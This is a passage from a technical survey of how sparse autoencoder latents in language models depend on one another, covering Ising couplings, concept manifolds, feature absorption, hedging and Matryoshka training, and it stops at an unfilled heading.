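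The method can go wrong when the graph has loops. Suppose two unrelated contexts are each present on half of all tokens, and each multiplies the odds that A fires by 33, from a baseline of 1:99. A then fires with probability 0.01 when neither context is present, 0.25 when one is, and 0.92 when both are. B fires with the same probabilities, independently of A given the contexts. The Ising coupling of A and B is correctly zero, but the inverse covariance implies a partial correlation of 0.09, because it relies on the two contexts adding equal amounts to the probability. With 100,000 tokens, that error would look like a highly significant link.

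Fitting an Ising model exactly requires summing over all possible patterns to find the normalizing constant Z. With 20 latents there are about a million patterns, and with 512 there are far too many to compute. The usual shortcut is pseudo-likelihood, which Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) explain in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*. It uses logistic regression to predict the state of each unit from all the others. This gives two estimates of each coupling, which the method then averages. Bhalla and colleagues used a variant that keeps the two estimates equal throughout and adds a complexity penalty that sets weak couplings to zero.

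### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find groups of latents that represent a single continuous concept. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures. At layer 19, the activation vectors lay along a smooth curve, with similar temperatures close together. Ages formed a line, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. The researchers call such a curve or surface a concept manifold. When they moved a vector along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, so the model's output depends on this structure.

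An autoencoder can represent a manifold in three ways, which the researchers call capture, shattering and dilution.

| Regime | Latents for temperature | Predicted couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few latents fire at every temperature, and their strengths act as coordinates | Positive |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own narrow range of temperatures | Negative |
| Dilution | Many latents cover overlapping ranges, several for each temperature | Positive within a range, negative between distant ranges |

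One concept can therefore produce both attraction and exclusion, so the sign of a coupling doesn't show whether two latents belong together. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues ignored the signs when they searched for groups, then described each group by the average sign of its couplings, from −1 to +1. A small group with an average near +1 counts as capture, a large group near −1 as shattering, and a large group near zero as dilution.

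This classification can mistake composition for dilution. On Llama, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the last digit of a year, which fired every ten years, and other latents with information about the decade. Suppose an ideal version of this code has ten decade latents and ten digit latents, so that 1987 activates "1980s" and "7". Any two decade latents exclude each other, as do any two digit latents, which gives 90 negative couplings. If there is no separate latent for years in general, each of the 100 pairs of a decade and a digit has a positive coupling. The average sign is then 0.05, so these 20 latents would count as dilution even though the code is clearly compositional.

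The positive couplings in this example come from a shared cause, the presence of a year. If years make up 1% of tokens and are evenly spread over a century, a given decade latent and digit latent fire together 100 times as often as they would by chance, but they are independent among year tokens.

### Recovering known groups

To test whether couplings can reveal groups, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, with six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was a 128-dimensional vector, the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds plus a little noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to fire at a time.

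Compact groups of latents reconstructed the individual manifolds best when about four latents were active, the same as the number of manifolds in each data point. The coupling matrix was clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, when it showed distinct blocks that matched the true manifolds. The groups found this way reproduced all eight shapes. The blocks were weak with fewer active latents and fragmented with more.

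However, the manifolds in each data point were chosen at random, so no context made two of them appear together. Almost all strong dependence between latents came from sharing a manifold, and simply counting how often latents fired together might have found the same blocks. The benchmark shows that the couplings can recover groups, but it doesn't test whether they can distinguish these groups from latents that merely share a topic.

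For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than about 85% of the variance. None captured a manifold with a compact group of latents. Reconstruction of the manifolds kept improving as more latents were included, well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. They concluded that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

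Another test compared five measures of similarity between latents. It used the three latents that best represented each of colours, days and temperature, and checked whether each measure separated the three groups. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated them most clearly, while decoder similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. This supports using firing patterns rather than geometry, but gives no reason to prefer the Ising model over conditional probability, which takes much less computation. The test also used only nine latents, and colours, days and temperatures rarely share a context, so it was not a difficult test for measures that ignore shared causes.

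Finally, the researchers searched for groups without using known concepts. In an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active per token on average, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found one they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They consider the method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

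Exclusion is especially hard to estimate at this scale because detecting it takes a large sample. The average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, so two such latents would fire together by chance on only about four tokens in a million.

### Irreducible features and the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, took a different approach. They asked when several dimensions should count as a single feature. Their definition calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

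- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions than the whole.

The latitude and longitude of a place are an example of the first kind of split, and a code with a separate direction for each dog breed is an example of the second. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

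A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, have zero correlation if the points are evenly spread, but they are strongly dependent, because when one is 1, the other must be 0. Rotating the circle doesn't change its shape, so the coordinates are dependent at every angle. The circle also isn't a mixture, because no large share of its points lies along a single line.

Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores, which they computed only for two-dimensional slices of the data. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a slice's two coordinates over 1,000 rotation angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

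They grouped the latents of autoencoders for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by decoder similarity and ranked the clusters by a combination of the two scores. The clusters for days, months and 20th-century years, which form circles at layer 7, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the scores another way, the months cluster fell to 105th. The ranking therefore helps find candidates, but there is no clear line between reducible and irreducible features.

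The weekday circle also shows that reducibility depends on geometry as well as co-occurrence. A token can't be both Monday and Tuesday, so if each day had its own direction in a seven-dimensional space, the days would form a mixture, like the breeds of dog, and be reducible. On a circle, a thin band can cover at most two of the seven days, or 29% of the points if the days are equally common, so the mixture index is low and the days can be irreducible.

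A circle of weekdays would be more convincing as a single feature if the model also used the positions between days. Engels and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. A circle found through an autoencoder's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the vectors, shifting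 the relevant scores by 2.01 compared with 2.58 on layer 8 of Mistral. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a model can have an irreducible feature without being able to calculate with it.

### Causes without a latent

Bhalla and colleagues write that the Ising model can distinguish structural links from spurious ones, but it can only account for causes that have a latent. Kruis and Maris (2016) proved a stronger limit in *Three representations of the Ising model*, showing that every Ising model is mathematically equivalent to one in which the units don't affect one another and hidden variables cause all the associations.

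The proof is short if all the couplings have the same positive value J. If θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average of exp(θm) over θ is exp(m²/2) for any number m. Setting m = √J·(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) makes m²/2 equal to the sum of J·sᵢsⱼ over all pairs of latents, plus a constant. The coupling part of the Ising formula is therefore an average of exp(θm), up to a constant factor. Since exp(θm) is a product with one factor for each latent, the latents are independent given θ, which makes θ a hidden common cause. If the couplings differ, the same argument needs several hidden variables.

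Latents of the same autoencoder don't act on one another, so a non-zero coupling between two of them means only that the other latents don't account for their dependence.

Statistical methods can partly separate direct links from shared causes that affect many latents at once. *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010) treats the Gaussian case, where a few hidden variables influence many observed ones. *Rejoinder* (2012), a reply to comments on that paper, explains that the inverse covariance matrix of the observed variables is the sum of a sparse part, which contains the direct links, and a low-rank part, which contains the effects of the hidden variables. Low rank means that a few patterns generate all the entries. Under suitable conditions, the method can separate the two parts. A hidden topic that influences hundreds of latents would show up in the low-rank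 part, but a hidden cause of just two latents looks the same as a direct link. The method would also need to be adapted to on-off data.

Engels and colleagues' definition of a reducible feature removes one hidden cause of dependence, whether the feature is active, by considering only tokens on which it is. In the years example, the decade and the digit are independent among those tokens, so the definition correctly classifies the feature as reducible. Other shared causes can still make a reducible feature look irreducible. For example, places mentioned in text are concentrated in a few regions, so even latitude and longitude are unlikely to be fully independent.

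### Thresholds and fixed numbers of active latents

The Ising model records only whether a latent is on, not how strongly. Suppose C in the legal example is weak on half of the tokens where it is on and strong on the other half. A and B each fire with probability 0.2 when C is weak and 0.8 when it is strong, which still averages 0.5. Among tokens where C is on, A and B then fire together 36% more often than chance predicts, so conditioning on whether C is on no longer removes the dependence.

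Recording only whether latents are on or off can also hide how they are related. The latents for "some of" and "all of" described earlier are both on for "most of", but one weakens as the other strengthens. The Ising model captures only that they fire together. Engels and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full activation strengths, though their scores depend on other choices, such as the width of the band.

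A TopK autoencoder creates dependence between latents by keeping only the k strongest on each token. If k is 4 and there are 512 otherwise unrelated latents, any two fire together about 25% less often than independence predicts. With 32,768 latents and a k of 64, the shortfall is only 1.6%. But in both cases, the states of all but one latent determine the state of the last, and most patterns are impossible, which violates the Ising model's assumption that every pattern can occur. Bhalla and colleagues searched for new groups in an autoencoder that instead limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, which makes the problem less severe.

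Psychologists face a similar problem when they study depression only in people who have at least a certain number of symptoms. Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* that this selection weakens positive links between symptoms and can make weak or absent links negative. Their correction calculates Z from only the symptom patterns that the selection allows. The same principle could apply to TopK, but separate logistic regressions would not work because the other latents already determine each latent's state.

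### Dependence among three or more latents

Some dependencies don't appear in pairs. Suppose latents A and B each fire on half of all tokens, independently, and a third latent fires when exactly one of them does. Each pair is independent, so the couplings in a fitted Ising model are all zero, even though any two of the latents determine the third.

Shared causes often produce dependence of this kind. Suppose the legal example also has a latent E that behaves just like A and B, and that C has no latent. When B is off, A being on multiplies the odds of E by about 25, because it suggests that the text is legal. When B is on, the text is already very likely to be legal, so A multiplies the odds of E by only 1.7. An Ising model has to use the same factor in both cases, so a poor fit to triples can be a sign of a hidden cause that is either on or off.

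Neuroscientists have studied the same issue in recordings of nerve cells. Correlations between pairs of cells in the retina explain the cells' joint activity almost completely under some conditions but not others. Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014) investigated why in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*, using a model circuit in which shared input creates the correlations.

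Olsen and colleagues fitted pairwise models to neurons in the brains of rats. The fits were excellent for groups of fewer than 20 neurons and generally worse for larger groups. Earlier theory explains part of the success with small groups: if the average number of neurons active at once is far below one, a pairwise model will fit well whatever the true structure, because three neurons almost never fire together. In an autoencoder, the average number of latents active on a token (L0) is often 64 or more. The good fits for small groups of neurons are therefore no reason to expect pairwise models to fit latents well.

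Adding triples to the model is difficult because the number of parameters grows quickly and joint events are rare (Cayco-Gajic, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2018, *A Moment-Based Maximum Entropy Model for Fitting Higher-Order Interactions in Neural Data*). An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about six trillion triples. If its L0 is 64, three average latents would fire together by chance about once in 130 million tokens.

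A more practical approach is to test only selected groups. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) looks for sets of general "parent" latents that are all active together on at least a minimum share of the tokens where a more specific "child" latent is active. Latents that fire almost everywhere would pass this test for any child, so the method also scores how closely the set matches the child's representation. Judging the parents jointly gave more reliable structures than judging each one separately. However, the resulting graph then guides further training of the autoencoder, so some links in the finished autoencoder may be there because of that training.

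## Dependencies created by the way sparse autoencoders are trained

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check counts of latents against the true features. They can make this check with artificial data. They choose a few directions to serve as features, decide how often each one appears and with which others, and add up the directions present to make activation vectors. They then train an autoencoder on these vectors. If the latents depend on one another in ways that the chosen features do not, the autoencoder introduced those dependencies.

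### Absorption

Suppose a child feature appears only when a parent feature does, as a feature for the word "short" appears only with a feature for words starting with S. Suppose also that their directions, c and p, are perpendicular unit vectors and that each feature has strength 1 when present. A token's vector is then p if only the parent is present and p + c if both are.

The obvious solution is one latent for each feature, with decoder directions p and c. On a token with both features, each latent activates with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty, which sums the strengths, is 2. Alternatively, the child's latent can have the merged direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. That latent alone, at strength √2 (about 1.41), reconstructs p + c exactly, and the parent's latent can stay inactive. Nothing changes on tokens with only the parent. Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so training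 favors the merged direction because its sparsity penalty is lower.

Simple encoder weights are enough for this. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its strength is 1 on the vector p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. Gradual training can also reach this solution without getting stuck, because the sparsity penalty falls steadily along the way. If the child's latent supplies a share δ of the parent, the penalty on a token with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

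Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and produced it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature, the parent, appeared in 25% of samples, and each of the others appeared in 5%. When all four appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, appear only with the parent, still in 5% of samples. The parent latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the parent and child directions. In one run, this merged latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly √2. The other two features were unaffected.

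The table shows what this does to the counts for 10,000 tokens.

| | True features | Latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent on | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Child on | 500 | 500 |
| Both on | 500 | 0 |
| Both, if independent | 125 | 100 |
| P(parent, given child) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | −0.11 |

A perfect implication has turned into a perfect exclusion.

Real features vary in strength, so absorption can be incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary, the merged latent contributed a fixed strength of about 0.78 for the parent on every token with both features, and the parent latent supplied any remainder. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all when it had strength 0.75. They call this partial absorption. A count of how often the two latents fire together then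 depends on the threshold for treating a latent as active.

This can happen even when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In another experiment, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's appearances. When both were present, the parent latent still fired, but at 0.67 instead of 1. With a stronger sparsity penalty, it again stopped firing in these cases. The merged latent then also fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone, so the reconstruction included the parent at about half strength even though it was absent.

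Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues tested an autoencoder that allows an average of two active latents per sample, on data with twelve features. The parent appeared in 40% of samples, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all samples. On average, 2.14 features were present, slightly more than the limit. The autoencoder learned absorption, which uses one fewer latent on the 24% of samples with both parent and child and so lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90.

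*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse, in which several child features collapse into the direction they share. Suppose k sibling features are present and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. If the sparsity penalty is λ per active latent, giving each sibling its own latent adds kλ to the loss, while using one shared latent adds λ plus an error of kα². The shared latent therefore gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three siblings with α = 0.5. In all 30 synthetic settings tested, the switch to a shared latent happened within 15% of the predicted λ. Siblings that always fire together in the network could thus show up as a single latent, leaving no co-occurrence between latents to count.

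### Spelling tests in real models

To look for absorption in a real model, researchers need a feature they can label without the autoencoder, so Chanin and colleagues used a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few worked examples, such as "tartan" followed by T, and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activation vectors, then looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

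In a layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

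The researchers then switched off the latents one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the scores for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while switching off any other latent lowered it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching it off had no significant effect, so the spelling information did pass through this latent.

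To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had some similarity to the probe and its effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders.

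The rate undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the parent latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token, so switching off latents on the word itself has little effect.

A letter's latent can fail to activate on a word starting with that letter for reasons other than absorption. In one layer 0 autoencoder, the letter L has one latent for lower case and another for upper case. The two are truly mutually exclusive because a token can't start with both. Chanin and colleagues distinguished this kind of split from absorption by checking whether adding a second latent to the classifier clearly improved its F1 score.

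Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a version of the test that works at every layer. They replaced the switching-off experiments with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute less than the activation vector itself contains, the score for that word is

absorbed / (absorbed + main)

where "main" is the contribution of the main latents and "absorbed" is that of the other latents with a positive contribution. For example, if the activation vector contains 10 units of "starts with S", the main latents supply 6 and others supply 3, the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly, with zero for words where the main latents supply enough. The published charts show one minus this value, so higher is better.

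Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum for how much the other latents must contribute or how similar they must be to the probe, so the slight accidental overlaps between directions that occur in superposition also count. Comparisons between autoencoders are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

One study compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, trained on two models, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the basic type with a sparsity penalty had the worst absorption. Greater width made absorption worse for every type except the Matryoshka autoencoder, where the change was small. A higher L0 (more active latents per token) reduced absorption. Autoencoders of every width were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so some of the width effect could reflect less complete training of the wider ones.

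First letters are an unusual test case because each word has exactly one parent, its first letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the method to families of concepts, where one concept implies another through meaning rather than spelling.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. With too few latents, a different fault appears. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied it in *Feature Hedging* using the smallest possible case, two features and one latent. The first feature appeared in 25% of samples, and they varied how often the second appeared with and without it.

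| Relation | P(second, given first) | P(second, without first) | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | The first feature |
| Second implies first | 0.20 | 0 | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Anti-correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | The first minus some of the second |

Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature in all four cases. It mixes the two because training minimises squared reconstruction error, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones. In the implied case, with both features at strength 1 and at right angles, a latent pointing exactly along the first feature gives a squared error of 0 when that feature appears alone and 1 when both appear. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.20. Tilting the latent 13 degrees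 towards the second feature lowers the average to about 0.15, the minimum possible. The second feature's share is then 0.24 of the first's, close to the quarter or so that Chanin and colleagues found.

When the two features were independent, the constant vector b included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, its average. The first feature carries no information about the second in this case, so the latent adds none of the second feature. When the two are correlated, the latent adjusts the average up or down, which explains the sign of the mixture.

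Of the three cases, a stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. There, a latent that contains some of the second feature also fires when that feature appears alone, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty doesn't help in the implied case, because the second feature never appears alone, or in the anti-correlated case, because the negative share of the second feature doesn't make the latent fire more often. With two latents instead of one, the autoencoder perfectly recovered both features in the correlated and anti-correlated cases. Ordinary correlation is therefore harmless in this setting if the autoencoder is wide enough, but a perfect implication leads to absorption.

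| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation needed | Implication, or something close to it | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Effect on the general latent's encoder | Subtracts the specific feature | Adds the specific feature |
| Effect of greater width | Worse | Better |

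To detect hedging in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new ones represent. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. They tested autoencoders with widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The difference was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it stayed above zero at every width.

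Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because the new latents lie where activation vectors vary most, and the old ones may shift there for other reasons. A single example is easier to interpret. When the researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192, it came to represent style sheets linked in HTML. The old latent that lost most to it was one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

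### Combinations learned in place of their parts

Absorption and hedging distort how an autoencoder represents individual features. An autoencoder can also learn only combinations of features and not represent the individual features at all. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two pairs of features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each sample had one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the samples into two dimensions, storing the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. They then trained autoencoders on these two-dimensional vectors.

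The autoencoders mostly learned combinations of colour and shape. Their decoder directions lay on the diagonals between the feature axes, so a latent stood for "red circle" rather than "red" or "circle". When colour and shape always had equal strength, five training runs produced a total of one latent that matched a true feature. The sparsity penalty may explain this, since a red circle with both features at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1.41 as one latent and 2 as two. Anders and colleagues concede that the combinations may be the more natural description of such data.

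The result was even cleaner when the two strengths varied independently, which follows from how the penalty is calculated. If the strengths x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty for using the parts is x + y, which averages 1. A vector off the diagonal needs two diagonal latents, whose strengths add up to √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94. Two latents are active either way, so the combinations have a smaller sum of strengths but the same L0.

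When single features appeared in 75% of samples, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but not reliably. By the same calculation, learning combinations gives a lower loss only if combinations make up more than about 78% of samples. Here they made up 25%, so learning the individual features should give a much lower loss, and some of these autoencoders may not have reached the best solution. Adding a penalty for similar decoder directions didn't help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four true directions.

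Two colours and two shapes give four parts and four combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 parts and 100 combinations, and each combination would be much rarer. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the parts in such cases, so their experiment shows only that an autoencoder can miss a compositional code.

An autoencoder with more latents than there are features can have the same effect even when the features are independent. In another toy experiment, four independent features each appeared in 20% of samples, and the autoencoder had eight latents. Of the four extra latents, two died, one duplicated another latent, and one came to represent two of the features together. When this last latent fired, the separate latents for those two features stayed silent. The two features appeared together in 4% of samples, the rate expected by chance, but their separate latents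 would appear to exclude each other.

### Tied weights

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. In the example with p and c, the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c and its decoder direction is p. The child latent's encoder direction points along c and its decoder direction along p + c. A tied autoencoder rules out absorption of this kind because it uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

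In toy experiments, a tied autoencoder recovered the parent and child features separately, including when ten features shared nine dimensions, though it no longer reconstructed the vectors perfectly. With eight latents and four independent features, it learned the four features and the remaining latents died.

Tied autoencoders failed when they had too few latents. In one experiment with 20 features and five latents, two strong features never fired without a weaker third. The third feature had no latent of its own, so the latents for the two strong features each included part of it. Tied autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B also showed something resembling absorption, which fits this result if even wide autoencoders have fewer latents than the model has features.

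Tying the encoder and decoder weights could still help detect absorption. An untied autoencoder can add a parent feature's direction to the decoder directions of two latents while its encoder keeps them from firing together. In a tied autoencoder, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so the shared parent direction also affects when the latents fire. If two latents rarely fire together in an untied autoencoder but their counterparts in a tied one do, absorption is a likely explanation.

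How strongly a latent fires can also indicate whether it mixes features. In the experiment with 20 features, the mixed latents fired strongly when their main feature was present and weakly when only the third feature was, so a histogram of their strengths had several peaks, while a clean latent's had one. The researchers used this to improve training by penalising a latent's overlap with the vectors on which it fired only weakly. With the five latents above, this recovered the true features. When they made the shared feature strong, the method recovered clean directions but lost that feature. The method hasn't worked well on real models, perhaps because the peaks overlap.

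### Links that follow from the architecture

Some dependencies appear even when every latent represents its feature correctly. A top-k autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses this type to study singular and plural. Suppose k is 3 and three latents fire at strengths of 5, 4 and 2. If another feature's latent reaches 3 on the same token, the autoencoder switches off the latent at 2, although its feature is as strong as before. Weak features will therefore seem to occur with strong ones less often than they do.

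Under the ordinary sparsity penalty, latents compete only when their decoder directions overlap. If two latents' directions are at right angles, the best strength for a feature of size s is s − λ/2, whatever the other latent does. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this penalty, too, as a form of competition because it limits the total strength of all latents, but the penalty only grows in proportion to that total and sets no fixed limit on it.

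Another dependency arises because a latent's activation can't be negative. Some quantities in a network can be either positive or negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent each one, one for each sign. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs among latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions. The product is near 1 when the directions in each pair are nearly opposite. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens had a partner with which this product was above 0.9.

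A vector that raises the input to one of these latents lowers the input to the other, so they should rarely fire together. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they never coincide, phi is −0.67, which is far larger in magnitude than the values for rare latents. A search for mutually exclusive latents would probably find these pairs first, even though each pair describes a single axis.

The axis seems to come from the language model rather than from autoencoder training. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense latents and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, many dense latents still appeared. Some pairs also seem to track changes of topic. A pair at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B switched as one text moved between facts about a casino and the search for a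 buyer. The same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference in another text, so the exclusion is not between two fixed concepts.

Two latents with similar encoder directions tend to fire together, because each latent fires when the activation vector extends far enough along its encoder direction. This happens even if the activation vectors contain no features. For example, suppose the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, and each latent fires on 1% of them. If the encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the latents fire together nearly 40 times as often as they would if they were independent. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, they fire together about 13 times as often.

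Decoder similarity can't replace encoder similarity when judging whether two latents fire together. In the absorption example, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which makes the latents look related, but the two encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.71, so the latents never fire together.

### Matryoshka training

A Matryoshka autoencoder discourages absorption by reconstructing each vector several times, using more of its latents each time. Chanin and colleagues trained some that reconstructed each vector from only the first 128 latents, then from the first 512, and so on up to all 32,768. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at all levels. Common, general features tend to end up in the first group because they reduce the error most.

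This increases the loss when a parent latent in the first group fails to fire. If the child's latent is in a later group, the first reconstruction can't use it. On a token with the vector p + c, the squared error of that reconstruction is then 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't.

However, the first group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues showed this with one parent feature, three child features and a first group of one latent, which was meant to represent the parent. When they trained this latent only on its own level, it mixed in the children. When they gave the first level no weight, the latent's encoder subtracted the children, as in ordinary absorption. With a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled and the latent was almost perfect.

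This balance depends on how common the children are. When the three children appeared with the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight suited all three, and the best compromise still had slight absorption of a rarer child and slight hedging of the most common one.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders that gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders in several tests, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights on the inner levels gave better results in one test of removing unwanted concepts but not in a closely related test, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

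Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores but reconstructed activation vectors less accurately than top-k autoencoders at the same sparsity. The advantage Matryoshka autoencoders had in removing unwanted concepts on the larger model disappeared on the smaller one, Pythia-160M.

### Hidden and invented links

Two latents that never fire together may represent features where one implies the other. If latents stop firing in an experiment when an adjective is added to a noun, a more specific latent may have absorbed their directions.

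The safest check is to train a probe for the general feature and apply it to the tokens on which the specific latent fires. If the probe finds the feature there but the general latent does not fire, the implication is real and the autoencoder has hidden it. This check requires knowing which feature to look for. In their absorption study, Chanin and colleagues suggested searching the weights for latents with similar decoders and opposed encoders, which needs no labels, but they warned that this asymmetry may have other causes. The signal could also be faint, since the latent for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe. Chanin and colleagues also hoped that meta-autoencoders, which split latents into smaller parts, might recover an absorbed feature.

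The autoencoder can also produce links that appear in the counts. In the tied experiment with 20 features and five latents, two latents each contained part of a third feature besides its own. When only that third feature was present, both latents fired weakly. In the legal example, by contrast, the context made two real features more likely, and both were present when their latents fired together.

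Raising the threshold for "on" would remove many of these false links, because the firing behind them is weak, but it would also remove some real ones. In the example of partial absorption, the parent latent fired at only 0.22 when both features were fully present, so a threshold of 0.5 would count it as off and remove the remaining evidence of a perfect implication.

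## How a network stores features that tend to occur together

A network learns from text in which features depend on one another, and this may influence the directions it uses to represent them. If so, some relations between directions would exist regardless of the tool researchers used to look for them. Training a sparse autoencoder can also create links between latents that the network's features do not have.

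### Interference as noise

According to Elhage and colleagues (2022), overlap between features saves space in a network but causes interference. The network can limit this interference by keeping the features' directions close to right angles, and can filter out what remains with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative offset before the ReLU also removes small positive values.

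The opposite pairs mentioned earlier work this way. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is present, the stored number is 1. Multiplying it by each direction gives 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, the correct value for the absent feature. If both features are present, the stored number is 0 and the network loses both. Opposite directions therefore suit features that rarely occur together.

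### A network trained on lists of words

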